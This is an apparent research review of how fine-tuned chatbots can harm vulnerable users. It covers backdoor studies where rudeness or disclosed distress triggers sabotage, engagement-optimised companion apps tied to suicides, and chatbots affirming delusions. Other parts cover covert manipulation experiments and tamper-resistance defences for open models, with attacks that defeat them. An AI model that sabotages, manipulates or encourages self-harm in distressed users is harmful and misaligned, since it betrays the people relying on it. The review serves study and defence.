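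None of these experiments used distress as the cue. All the users in the therapy scenario were struggling with something, and the targets differed from the others in being gullible or dependent. But if a favourite colour can serve as a cue, there is no obvious reason why distress could not, provided that distressed people rate encouragement more highly than others do. The experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show whether real people do this. The question matters in practice because companies have an interest in approval and engagement, and the companion app Chai has trained its chatbots for engagement.

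### Stories about an insulted helper

A trainer who wants a chatbot to mistreat certain users can choose the cue that triggers the mistreatment. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment in which the cue was rudeness. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none with AI characters, in which one person asks another for advice on everyday matters. Both people stay polite in most of the stories, but in a few the person asking turns abusive, and the helper keeps a friendly tone but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

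The team then held ordinary conversations with the trained model about medicines, money, home safety and other subjects. Another model played the user, who either stayed polite or insulted the chatbot partway through. After training with 100 stories of sabotage, less than 2% of the total, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and none with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, reached 18.6% with 100 stories of sabotage and 59.9% with 2,000.

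A chatbot that withdraws a warning after a user angrily rejects it may only be giving in, not sabotaging the user. The original Kimi model occasionally did this, so the team ran a second test in which there was no earlier warning to withdraw. In one version, the user mentions an eight-month-old son while asking about something else. The user then insults the chatbot's writing style and asks whether to stir banana or honey into the boy's oatmeal. Honey can cause botulism in babies, and the user has given no sign of preferring it.

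After training on 2,000 stories of sabotage, GPT-4.1 recommended the unsafe option to rude users between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the question, and almost never to polite ones. This is good evidence of sabotage. With only 100 stories, the rate was close to zero even for rude users. The 16% in the longer conversations may therefore include a fair number of cases where the model backed down, or the learned behaviour may have been too weak to appear in a shorter exchange that looked less like the stories.

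Kimi trained on 100 stories of sabotage recommended the unsafe option to rude users 3.2% to 21.5% of the time. But a Kimi model trained only on harmless stories reached 12.6% on one question, so the lower figures are hard to interpret.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a user's behaviour as a cue, without any fixed password, and can apply it to subjects absent from the training data. It doesn't show that distress would work equally well as a cue. The insults contained swearing, contempt and capital letters, which are much easier to recognise than a hint of despair. A model trained to react to insults would endanger people who lash out in a crisis, but it would treat a quiet or apologetic person normally.

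### Distress as the cue

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to turn romantic and exploitative when a user disclosed acute emotional vulnerability. This work comes closest to malicious fine-tuning aimed at distressed users. The researchers built the model, along with several others, to test a method of finding hidden behaviour, and did not intend to release it as a product.

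The method compares a suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean model trained to imitate it on ordinary messages. The gap between the two models was nearly eight standard deviations above its usual size for messages disclosing acute vulnerability, but only about one above for messages that came close to the cue without meeting it. The suspect model had evidently learned to treat these disclosures differently from other messages, which is direct evidence that distress can serve as a cue. Because the method measures only internal activity, it can't establish how persuasive the replies would be to a lonely person.

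In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) trained counselling chatbots to steer users towards an outsider's goal over several turns but otherwise behave normally. Ordinary tests can miss such conditional behaviour, as they did in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

Researchers have deliberately produced steering, using rudeness as the cue in one experiment and disclosed vulnerability in another. The excessive agreement in the warmth experiments was a side effect of training for warmth. None of these studies set out to make a model overlook risk, but doing so would presumably not be difficult, since ordinary chatbots already overlook it so often.

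Someone who deliberately trains a chatbot to cause harm has to put the harmful behaviour into the training data, where an inspector could in principle find it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, however, produced its harmful replies itself, and users' ratings reinforced them. A company could therefore end up with a chatbot that targets its most dependent users without having any suspicious documents in its training data.

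## Documented harm, and whether people act on chatbot advice

People have come to harm after long conversations with chatbots, but no documented case has been confirmed as malicious fine-tuning. The closest case involves a companion app that ran a fine-tuned open model and optimised its replies to keep people talking.

### An open model tuned for engagement

The app is Chai, where users talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional people. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company built its chatbot in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They started from a version of GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on novels. They found that training on ordinary conversations made the chatbot bland, while training on fiction made it more captivating.

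GPT-J had only been pre-trained, so it had no safety training that further training on the novels could damage. Unless the app filtered its replies, the model would answer a user in distress with whatever text fit the character and the conversation so far.

The company then added a second, smaller model that scored possible replies. It learned from users' behaviour which replies were engaging. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user had asked for a different reply. At each turn the chatbot wrote several candidates, and the app sent the one with the highest score:

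$$r = \underset{r' \in S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R(r')$$

Here $S$ is the set of candidates and $R(r')$ is the score of candidate $r'$.

Using a scoring model to choose among candidate replies changes what users read without changing the chatbot's weights. As a made-up example, suppose a chatbot plays along with a dark idea in 20% of its candidate replies, and the scoring model always ranks those replies first because they keep people writing. With four candidates, the chance that none of them plays along is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the user gets such a reply 59% of the time.

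Selecting replies this way lengthened conversations by up to 70%. It also raised retention, the share of new users who kept coming back, by more than 30% relative to the same chatbot without selection. Irvine and colleagues measured retention over 30 days in randomly assigned groups of at least 10,000 people, so the effect on engagement is well established. With one small scoring model, every tenfold increase in the number of replies used to train it added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

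The score did not measure whether a conversation helped the user. Someone who wrote all night because they were desperate would have counted as a success. The stated aim was entertainment, so this was at worst careless optimisation rather than malice. Irvine and colleagues also planned to use the scores to fine-tune the chatbot itself on recent conversations. Williams and colleagues later simulated a similar process, and their model learned to encourage the harmful habits of its most susceptible users.

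### A death in Belgium

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, the default character on the chatbot app Chai. He was in his thirties, had two young children and had become very anxious about climate change. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that Eliza used GPT-J. According to a VICE article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company did not market the app for mental health and had trained the model itself.

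The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) recounts what La Libre's journalists found in the man's chat logs. He came to believe that Eliza and artificial intelligence could solve the climate crisis, and towards the end he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza agreed to take care of the planet. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him and wrote that they would live together "as one person, in paradise". His widow told La Libre that without these conversations he would still be alive.

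William Beauchamp, one of Chai's founders, told VICE that the company had responded by adding a feature that shows users a supportive message when a conversation turns to unsafe subjects. His co-founder Thomas Rialan said it would be wrong to blame the original GPT-J, because Chai's own work had made the model more emotional, fun and engaging. VICE's reporters still got harmful replies about suicide when they tried the app after the death, so the problem was not limited to one man's conversation. The Belgian newspaper De Standaard also tried the technology and reported in *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) that it could encourage suicide.

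Nobody can establish from this whether the chatbot caused his death. His widow knew him and may well be right, but he was already anxious before he began talking to it, and neither she nor anyone else can observe what he would have done otherwise.

It is also unclear which of Chai's decisions mattered. The fiction training, the character's description and the selection of replies could all have contributed, though selection may not have been running in his conversations. An unaltered GPT-J might have written similar things, since it had not been trained to avoid them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 505* lists the harm as unintentional. An automatic classifier assigned that label, so it is weak evidence by itself, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at Chai wanted to hurt a user.

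### Characters that encourage self-harm

Intent is easier to find among people who build their own chatbot characters. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes online communities that create chatbots advocating eating disorders or self-harm. Members use Reddit, 4chan and Discord to share ways of getting past the safeguards of both open and closed models. A person with no technical knowledge can publish a new character on the popular character platforms within minutes.

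Some communities deliberately make chatbot characters that encourage harm. But a character is usually a written description that the platform adds to the system prompt, so making one involves no training. López G. and colleagues point out that open models such as Meta's Llama also allow fine-tuning without oversight from the developer. These communities could therefore fine-tune a model maliciously, but this doesn't show that they have done so to harm vulnerable people.

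The people who build these characters may also have different aims from an attacker. Some are presumably ill themselves and want a companion that approves of the illness. Users who look for such a character know roughly what it will say, unlike patients deceived by a health chatbot. But knowing this does little to protect someone with an eating disorder, because the illness is often why they look for the character.

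In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) measured how 16 popular character platforms respond to harmful questions. On each platform, they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others, and divided the same 5,000 questions among the characters in each group. Another model judged the replies. On average, 65.1% of the platforms' replies were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The rate ranged from just under 39% on the safest platform to about 80% on the least safe, while every general-purpose model stayed below 25%.

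The contrast was especially large for questions that invited the chatbot to spread misconceptions. The general-purpose models almost never gave unsafe answers to these questions, but a typical platform gave them about 60% of the time. This is worrying for anyone who asks a character about an illness. Popular characters were also less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms may have little incentive to tighten their rules if that makes popular characters less appealing.

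Fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Many platforms fine-tune existing models to stay in character and talk more freely, but role-play instructions can weaken refusals on their own, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. Some of the unsafe replies may also be what users wanted, such as when a fictional villain speaks in character.

The 65.1% figure is also weak evidence of how often a platform would fail a person in crisis. The team picked particularly challenging questions, started a new chat for each, and had no separate category for self-harm or eating disorders. It also left out apps such as Replika, which offer one long-term companion. A character's answer to a single blunt question could be safer or more harmful than its answers after weeks of conversation.

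### Products that nobody meant to be harmful

In other cases, the people responsible did not want a dangerous product. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Researchers had designed it to give prepared answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, and NEDA took it down.

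Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said it had upgraded the system with generative AI. NEDA said it had not been told about the change and would not have approved it. Weight-loss advice that is harmless to many adults can harm the people Tessa served. The case also shows that an organisation can lose control of a chatbot's behaviour when a supplier changes the underlying system, even if nobody maliciously retrains a model.

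The best-known deaths involve much more capable chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in a lawsuit that he had become dependent on a character that acted as a romantic partner, and that it urged him to come home to it in their last exchange. Adam Raine, who was 16, died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents allege that it discouraged him from telling his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

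Both sides' descriptions of the Raine case could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times in a long conversation and still write something dangerous in between. This is one reason a test that checks only whether a chatbot ever mentions professional help could be misleading.

Neither lawsuit alleges that someone retrained an open model to hurt the boy. The cases are relevant because they concern the last steps between training and harm, in which a vulnerable person talked to a chatbot for a long time and, according to the families, its replies made things worse. They don't show how often this happens.

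### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* is the most detailed study of such conversations. Moore, Mehta and colleagues obtained the complete logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed in this way, and journalists referred a few. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The team left out people whose logs showed no sign of delusions.

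One of the 19 people came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others believed they had made scientific discoveries or gained supernatural powers. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

The team used a model to label every message, then checked every one it marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in just over half of the 69 confirmed cases of suicidal thoughts, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. They discouraged violence towards others after only 16.7% of the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts. It is unclear how often they encouraged it, because the paper gives 33.3% in one place and 17% in another.

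In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. Although this advice would delay the violence, it treated his delusion as true and did not reject his plan.

The paper classes more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, but this includes messages that merely summarise what the user said, which a good counsellor also does. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas are better evidence of a problem. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. That link may run in both directions, since people who are absorbed in a conversation are more likely to become affectionate.

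Everyone in the sample had reported harm and shown signs of delusion, so these rates can't be applied to chatbot users in general. Within the sample, though, the evidence is unusually good because the researchers could read what the chatbots wrote instead of relying on anyone's memory.

### What users and families report

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger but less certain body of evidence, accounts that the Human Line Project collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The team removed duplicates and accounts with too little detail, which left 185. Of these, 95 came from the users themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. ChatGPT was involved in about two thirds of the 185 accounts.

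Clinicians read the accounts in pairs and judged that 102 of them (55.1%) described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly confirmed the person's beliefs. More than half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and 16.8% mentioned losing a job. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts. Four, all written by someone other than the user, described a death by suicide.

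Only about a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 5.9% mentioned a psychotic disorder. If these figures are roughly right, a company could not protect everyone at risk by asking users about their medical history. But they may be too low, because a brief account could easily leave out a diagnosis, especially when a friend or relative wrote it. Among users who wrote for themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis.

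Nobody verified the accounts, and people who had no complaint had no reason to fill in the form. The form may also have shaped the answers, because the version for relatives listed delusions, divorce and job loss among the possible harms and asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether an account described delusions. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat the accounts as an early warning, not as a measure of how common the harm is or proof that chatbots caused it. The chat-log study drew on the same support group, so some people may appear in both.

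The two studies complement each other reasonably well, given these limits. The 185 accounts describe serious consequences but contain little direct evidence of how the chatbots behaved. The 19 logs record that behaviour, but for very few people. Neither study can show whether the replies changed what anyone did, which would require experiments.

### Do people follow ordinary advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of personal advice, a UK AI Security Institute study of 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether people had followed the advice.

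Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said yes, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Discussing a personal problem raised the share by about 16 percentage points. Much of the 75.6% may reflect a general readiness to try a friendly suggestion, or to say that one has.

Participants in the trial were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't rely on chatbots less when more is at stake. That concern is fair, but the advice was generally sound, and it is sensible to follow good advice about a serious problem. The trial can't show whether people would have noticed bad advice.

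The researchers tried to keep participants from receiving harmful advice. They trained a small model to spot harmful replies, and the system replaced those before participants saw them. A later review found that 0.09% of the replies were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 people would have seen at least one. The experiment is therefore evidence that people often act on a chatbot's advice, but not direct evidence that they act on harmful advice.

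Younger participants, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were among those more inclined to follow the advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect is small, but the model had only questionnaire answers, while a companion app may have months of conversation to draw on. Flattery was also associated with following advice, but the researchers did not vary it deliberately, so they can't say it was the cause.

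The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. At the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of participants in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety. Without a control group, someone might have blamed the chatbot for all of these cases. The individual stories and the 185 accounts have no comparison group, so they are open to the same mistake.

A more recent experiment gives a reason to doubt self-reports. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

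People rated the chatbot much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also wrote eight times as much, and affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. But people's decisions hardly differed. They promised an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

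Chatbots may still influence behaviour. Neither kind of adviser was trying to change anyone's mind, and when they suggested an amount, both suggested about £36 on average. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it would do, outside a conversation with a participant, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted to the other person. An agreeable adviser may leave people's choices unchanged, which is harmless when they are deciding on a donation but much less so when they plan to stop taking a medicine.

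*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. If the same is true of health advice, a model trained on obviously wrong answers would do less damage than one trained on the subtly wrong answers that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Malicious advice, unlike ordinary advice, is meant to make the user choose badly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such advice with 233 people and three versions of GPT-4o. One version tried to help, one had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics. All three had some information about the participant's personality. The researchers set the hidden aims with system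 prompts, not fine-tuning.

Participants read about a situation, such as a conflict with a close friend, and rated four possible responses before and after a conversation. One response was constructive, and the others involved withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself. People moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful assistant and 42.3% with the secretly manipulative one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics made no difference (41.5%). In decisions about purchases, about 60% moved to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant, 28.3% and 35.8%, one in its results and the other in its summary.

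In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of participants found the manipulative assistant helpful, nearly the same share as for the non-manipulative one, and only 8.1% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Malicious operators therefore might not need any skill in persuasion, only a model that will pursue their aim. But the participants were judging an invented person's problem and had nothing at stake, and people may give up an opinion about a stranger's quarrel much more easily than one about their own.

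Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, added small real stakes and many more participants. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 crowd-workers in the UK, the US and India. In the health experiments, participants compared two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to persuade them to choose one. The comparison group read cards that favoured one, so it also received one-sided information.

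When the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as fear and guilt, more people switched their preference than after reading the cards. With the same goal but no such instruction, the model changed no more minds than the cards did, and was worse at strengthening preferences people already had. Neither kind of conversation significantly changed whether people agreed to give up part of their pay for a trial supply or speak to a health adviser.

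In the investment experiments, by contrast, both versions of the model made people more willing to stake part of a bonus on their chosen strategy. Results also differed considerably between India and the other two countries. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the supplement experiments that chatbots can't change health behaviour, or from the investment experiments that they can.

The team also counted manipulative techniques in the conversations about public policy. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only the goal, but it was about equally persuasive in both cases. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar mismatch in 1,035 conversations about everyday concerns, including loneliness. In some of them, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Scores from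 four existing methods for detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved.

Asking a model to predict the change in belief directly worked better but was still far from reliable, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. An operator who scans conversations for guilt-tripping and threats could miss the ones that influence people most. Shen and colleagues measured only beliefs, so it is unknown whether anyone behaved differently afterwards.

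### Whether people at risk took part

Hardly any of this evidence comes from the people most at risk. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition or was receiving treatment. The UK trial included some people whose answers to a short questionnaire suggested depression or anxiety, but it did not recruit patients or study anyone in a crisis. Akbulut and colleagues recruited from the general pool of online workers, as did Shen and colleagues.

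These exclusions are right, but they leave both the size and the direction of the effect on people at risk unknown. Distress might make a person more suggestible, or too withdrawn to act on any advice. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem moved towards harmful purchases somewhat more often, but did not report such a link for the emotional decisions, which are closer to the concern here.

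One experiment involved real patients, though its chatbot was not designed to mislead them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that researchers gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. Those patients were less satisfied with the visit, found communication with the doctor less smooth and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Their doctors considered them less compliant but found their descriptions of symptoms clearer.

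The patients reported only what they intended to do, so they may have followed the advice after all, and sometimes a patient is right to question a doctor. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can affect patients' care without giving dramatic instructions, by changing what they ask for and how much they trust the person treating them. The study attributes the direction of the changes to the caution developers trained into the model. Someone who trained a model differently might be able to push patients in another direction, and doctors would see the patients' firm opinions without seeing where they came from.

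## Building models that resist harmful retraining

Preventing harmful retraining would protect vulnerable users without anyone having to predict how those users respond to bad advice. How much a developer can do to prevent it depends mainly on who holds the model's weights.

### Checks on a hosted model

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that never leaves the company's servers. Microsoft automatically screens the training file. If the file contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and a message tells the customer which categories were found, such as self-harm or violence. If the file passes, Microsoft tests the trained model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. A provider can also monitor the model in use and withdraw it.

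OpenAI screens customers' files and appears to test the trained models too, since customers on its forum complain about both checks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer says OpenAI rejected a file even though its own moderation tool had flagged nothing in it. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another says a model for planning data analysis failed the safety tests, although a model trained earlier on the same data had passed. These accounts are one-sided, but they suggest that false alarms are a real problem. A filter strict enough to catch subtly bad advice would presumably block a lot of harmless data too.

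The checks also miss some harmful fine-tuning. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a training file can look completely innocent, and that the finished model can pass its tests because it behaves harmfully only when given a cue known to the attacker. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code through OpenAI's commercial service. A file of subtly wrong health advice might likewise contain no violence, hatred or mention of self-harm for a filter to find. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

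A provider can still repair a model after training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, found that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made it less harmful but also worse at the customer's task. They therefore calculate a more useful change $\varepsilon$ during the training and add it at the end:

$$\varepsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{|\nabla h(w)|}$$

Here $h(w)$ is the error that a model with weights $w$ makes when predicting known harmful answers, $\nabla h(w)$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\rho$ sets the size of the change. This method reduced harmful replies by up to 21.2% on average, and the model did the customer's task as well as before.

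A malicious trainer with a downloaded model would skip this step, along with the file screening and the final test. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences that act during or after fine-tuning require someone to control the fine-tuning centrally. The developer of an open-weight model has to build the protection into the weights before release, and an attacker can then change those weights.

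### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, try to do this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training program then simulates short fine-tuning attacks on it, measures how much harm remains possible after each one, and adjusts the starting weights so that later attacks achieve less. In symbols, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

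$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a$ is a simulated attack and $a(\theta)$ is the model's weights after the attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures the harm that remains after the attack, and $\mathbb{E}_{a}$ averages this over the attacks. $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures the loss of ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts.

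Suppose version A of a model gives dangerous answers 1% of the time before an attack and 80% afterwards, while for version B the rates are 3% and 20%. Ordinary safety training would favour version A, but TAR would favour version B because its main term measures only the harm after the attack.

The measure of harm turned out to be crucial. When the team trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the simulated attack struggled for a few steps and then recovered. It worked better to make the attacked model uncertain about the next word, which the team measured by entropy:

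$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log p(w)$$

With two possible words, the entropy $H$ is 0.69 if both have a probability of 0.5, but about 0.06 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. A model with high entropy on a dangerous subject produces nearly random words.

The team applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and attacked it in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The tests used multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, where guessing scores 25%.

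| Subject | No defence | Best other defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR's protection looked strong, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR did much less to preserve refusals, which are more relevant to chatbots that give harmful advice. After fine-tuning attacks, disguised harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

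### Independent tests of TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran three of the original attacks on the TAR model with restricted biology knowledge five times each, varying only the random elements of the training. The original results fell within the range of these runs. But at least one run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

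An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability $q$ on each run, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs works is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each harmful retraining run had a 30% chance of success, an invented figure, at least one of five independent runs would succeed 83% of the time. A defence can therefore look good on average and still give little protection against someone who keeps trying.

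The retest also revealed side effects that the original tests had missed. The TAR model's score on school maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, because its answers were often nonsense, and it gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It also complied more often with other harmful requests, and on one test its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. Hardening a model against weapons research could therefore make it less safe for someone who asks about self-harm, although the retest did not examine such users separately.

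Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers claim only what they have tested, much as one security rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench*.

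*TamperBench* is a broader attempt to close this gap. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could look successful even if the resulting model complied with every request but had lost its general ability.

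They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The released TAR model reached 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama model, but even before any attack its general ability was only about 18%, compared with Llama's 45%. When the team applied TAR itself to three models, the average score after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and did not fall on the other two.

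Built-in defences did better against a weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. After the team tuned its settings, a defence called Booster lowered a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only to 0.41. This could help a company that fails to notice a few bad examples in its training data, but it would not stop someone who chooses bad examples on purpose and can use as many as they like.

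### Making harmful training backfire

Another approach lets an attacker retrain the model but makes the result useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a version called SEAM, which relies on gradients. The gradient of an error is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases the error fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

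Let $g_a$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a step of size $\eta$ to learn the harmful examples changes the error on ordinary tasks, $L_b$, roughly as follows:

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_a \cdot g_b$ is positive and the attacker's step also improves the model's ordinary abilities. If they point in opposite directions, it is negative and the same step damages those abilities. For example, if $g_a \cdot g_b$ is −0.8, a step of size 0.1 raises the ordinary error by about 0.08. SEAM trains the model before release so that the gradients oppose each other, by minimising

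$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta\,\frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{|g_a|\,|g_b|}$$

The last term is lowest, at −1, when the gradients are exactly opposed. $L_{\text{ul}}$ makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains it to refuse harmful requests, which also kept its other abilities stable. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

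In the original experiments, SEAM barely reduced a Llama 2 model's abilities. Its average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it could still learn most harmless tasks about as well as before. It also refused fewer safe requests, 16% compared with 24%. The team then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples. Mild attacks left it mostly harmless, while the most aggressive one brought its general score below 30%, close to the score from guessing on some of the tests. When only a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the defended model kept its abilities and scored 9.5 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 76.6 for an undefended model.

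The defence is weaker when the attacker's data differs from the data used to build it. In one experiment, Wang, Zhu and Wang built the defence with seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining seven. Strong attacks still destroyed the model, but the gentlest one raised its harmfulness score to 11.7 and left its general score at 49.7%. The researchers count a model as compromised when harmfulness exceeds 10 and general ability exceeds 30%, so this attack narrowly succeeded. They also acknowledge that they have not tested very large models, and that future attackers might find ways to teach a model a specific harmful task while preserving its abilities.

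Independent results are discouraging for this family of defences too. Hossain and colleagues did not test SEAM, but they tested SDD, which is also meant to make a model deteriorate under harmful training. After malicious attacks, two models with SDD scored on average within 0.04 of the undefended ones on the harmfulness scale. More generally, Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that methods simpler than fine-tuning can defeat safeguards that suppress harmful knowledge without removing it (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, 2026).

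### Leaving knowledge out from the start

A developer can avoid having to suppress harmful knowledge by never teaching it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data. A program first kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of technical terms, which was more than 90% of the data. A small language model could then read the rest and decide what to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

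The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the full set. The strictest filter had no second check and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed about 8% of the pre-training data. The filtered models did about as well as those trained on the full set on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

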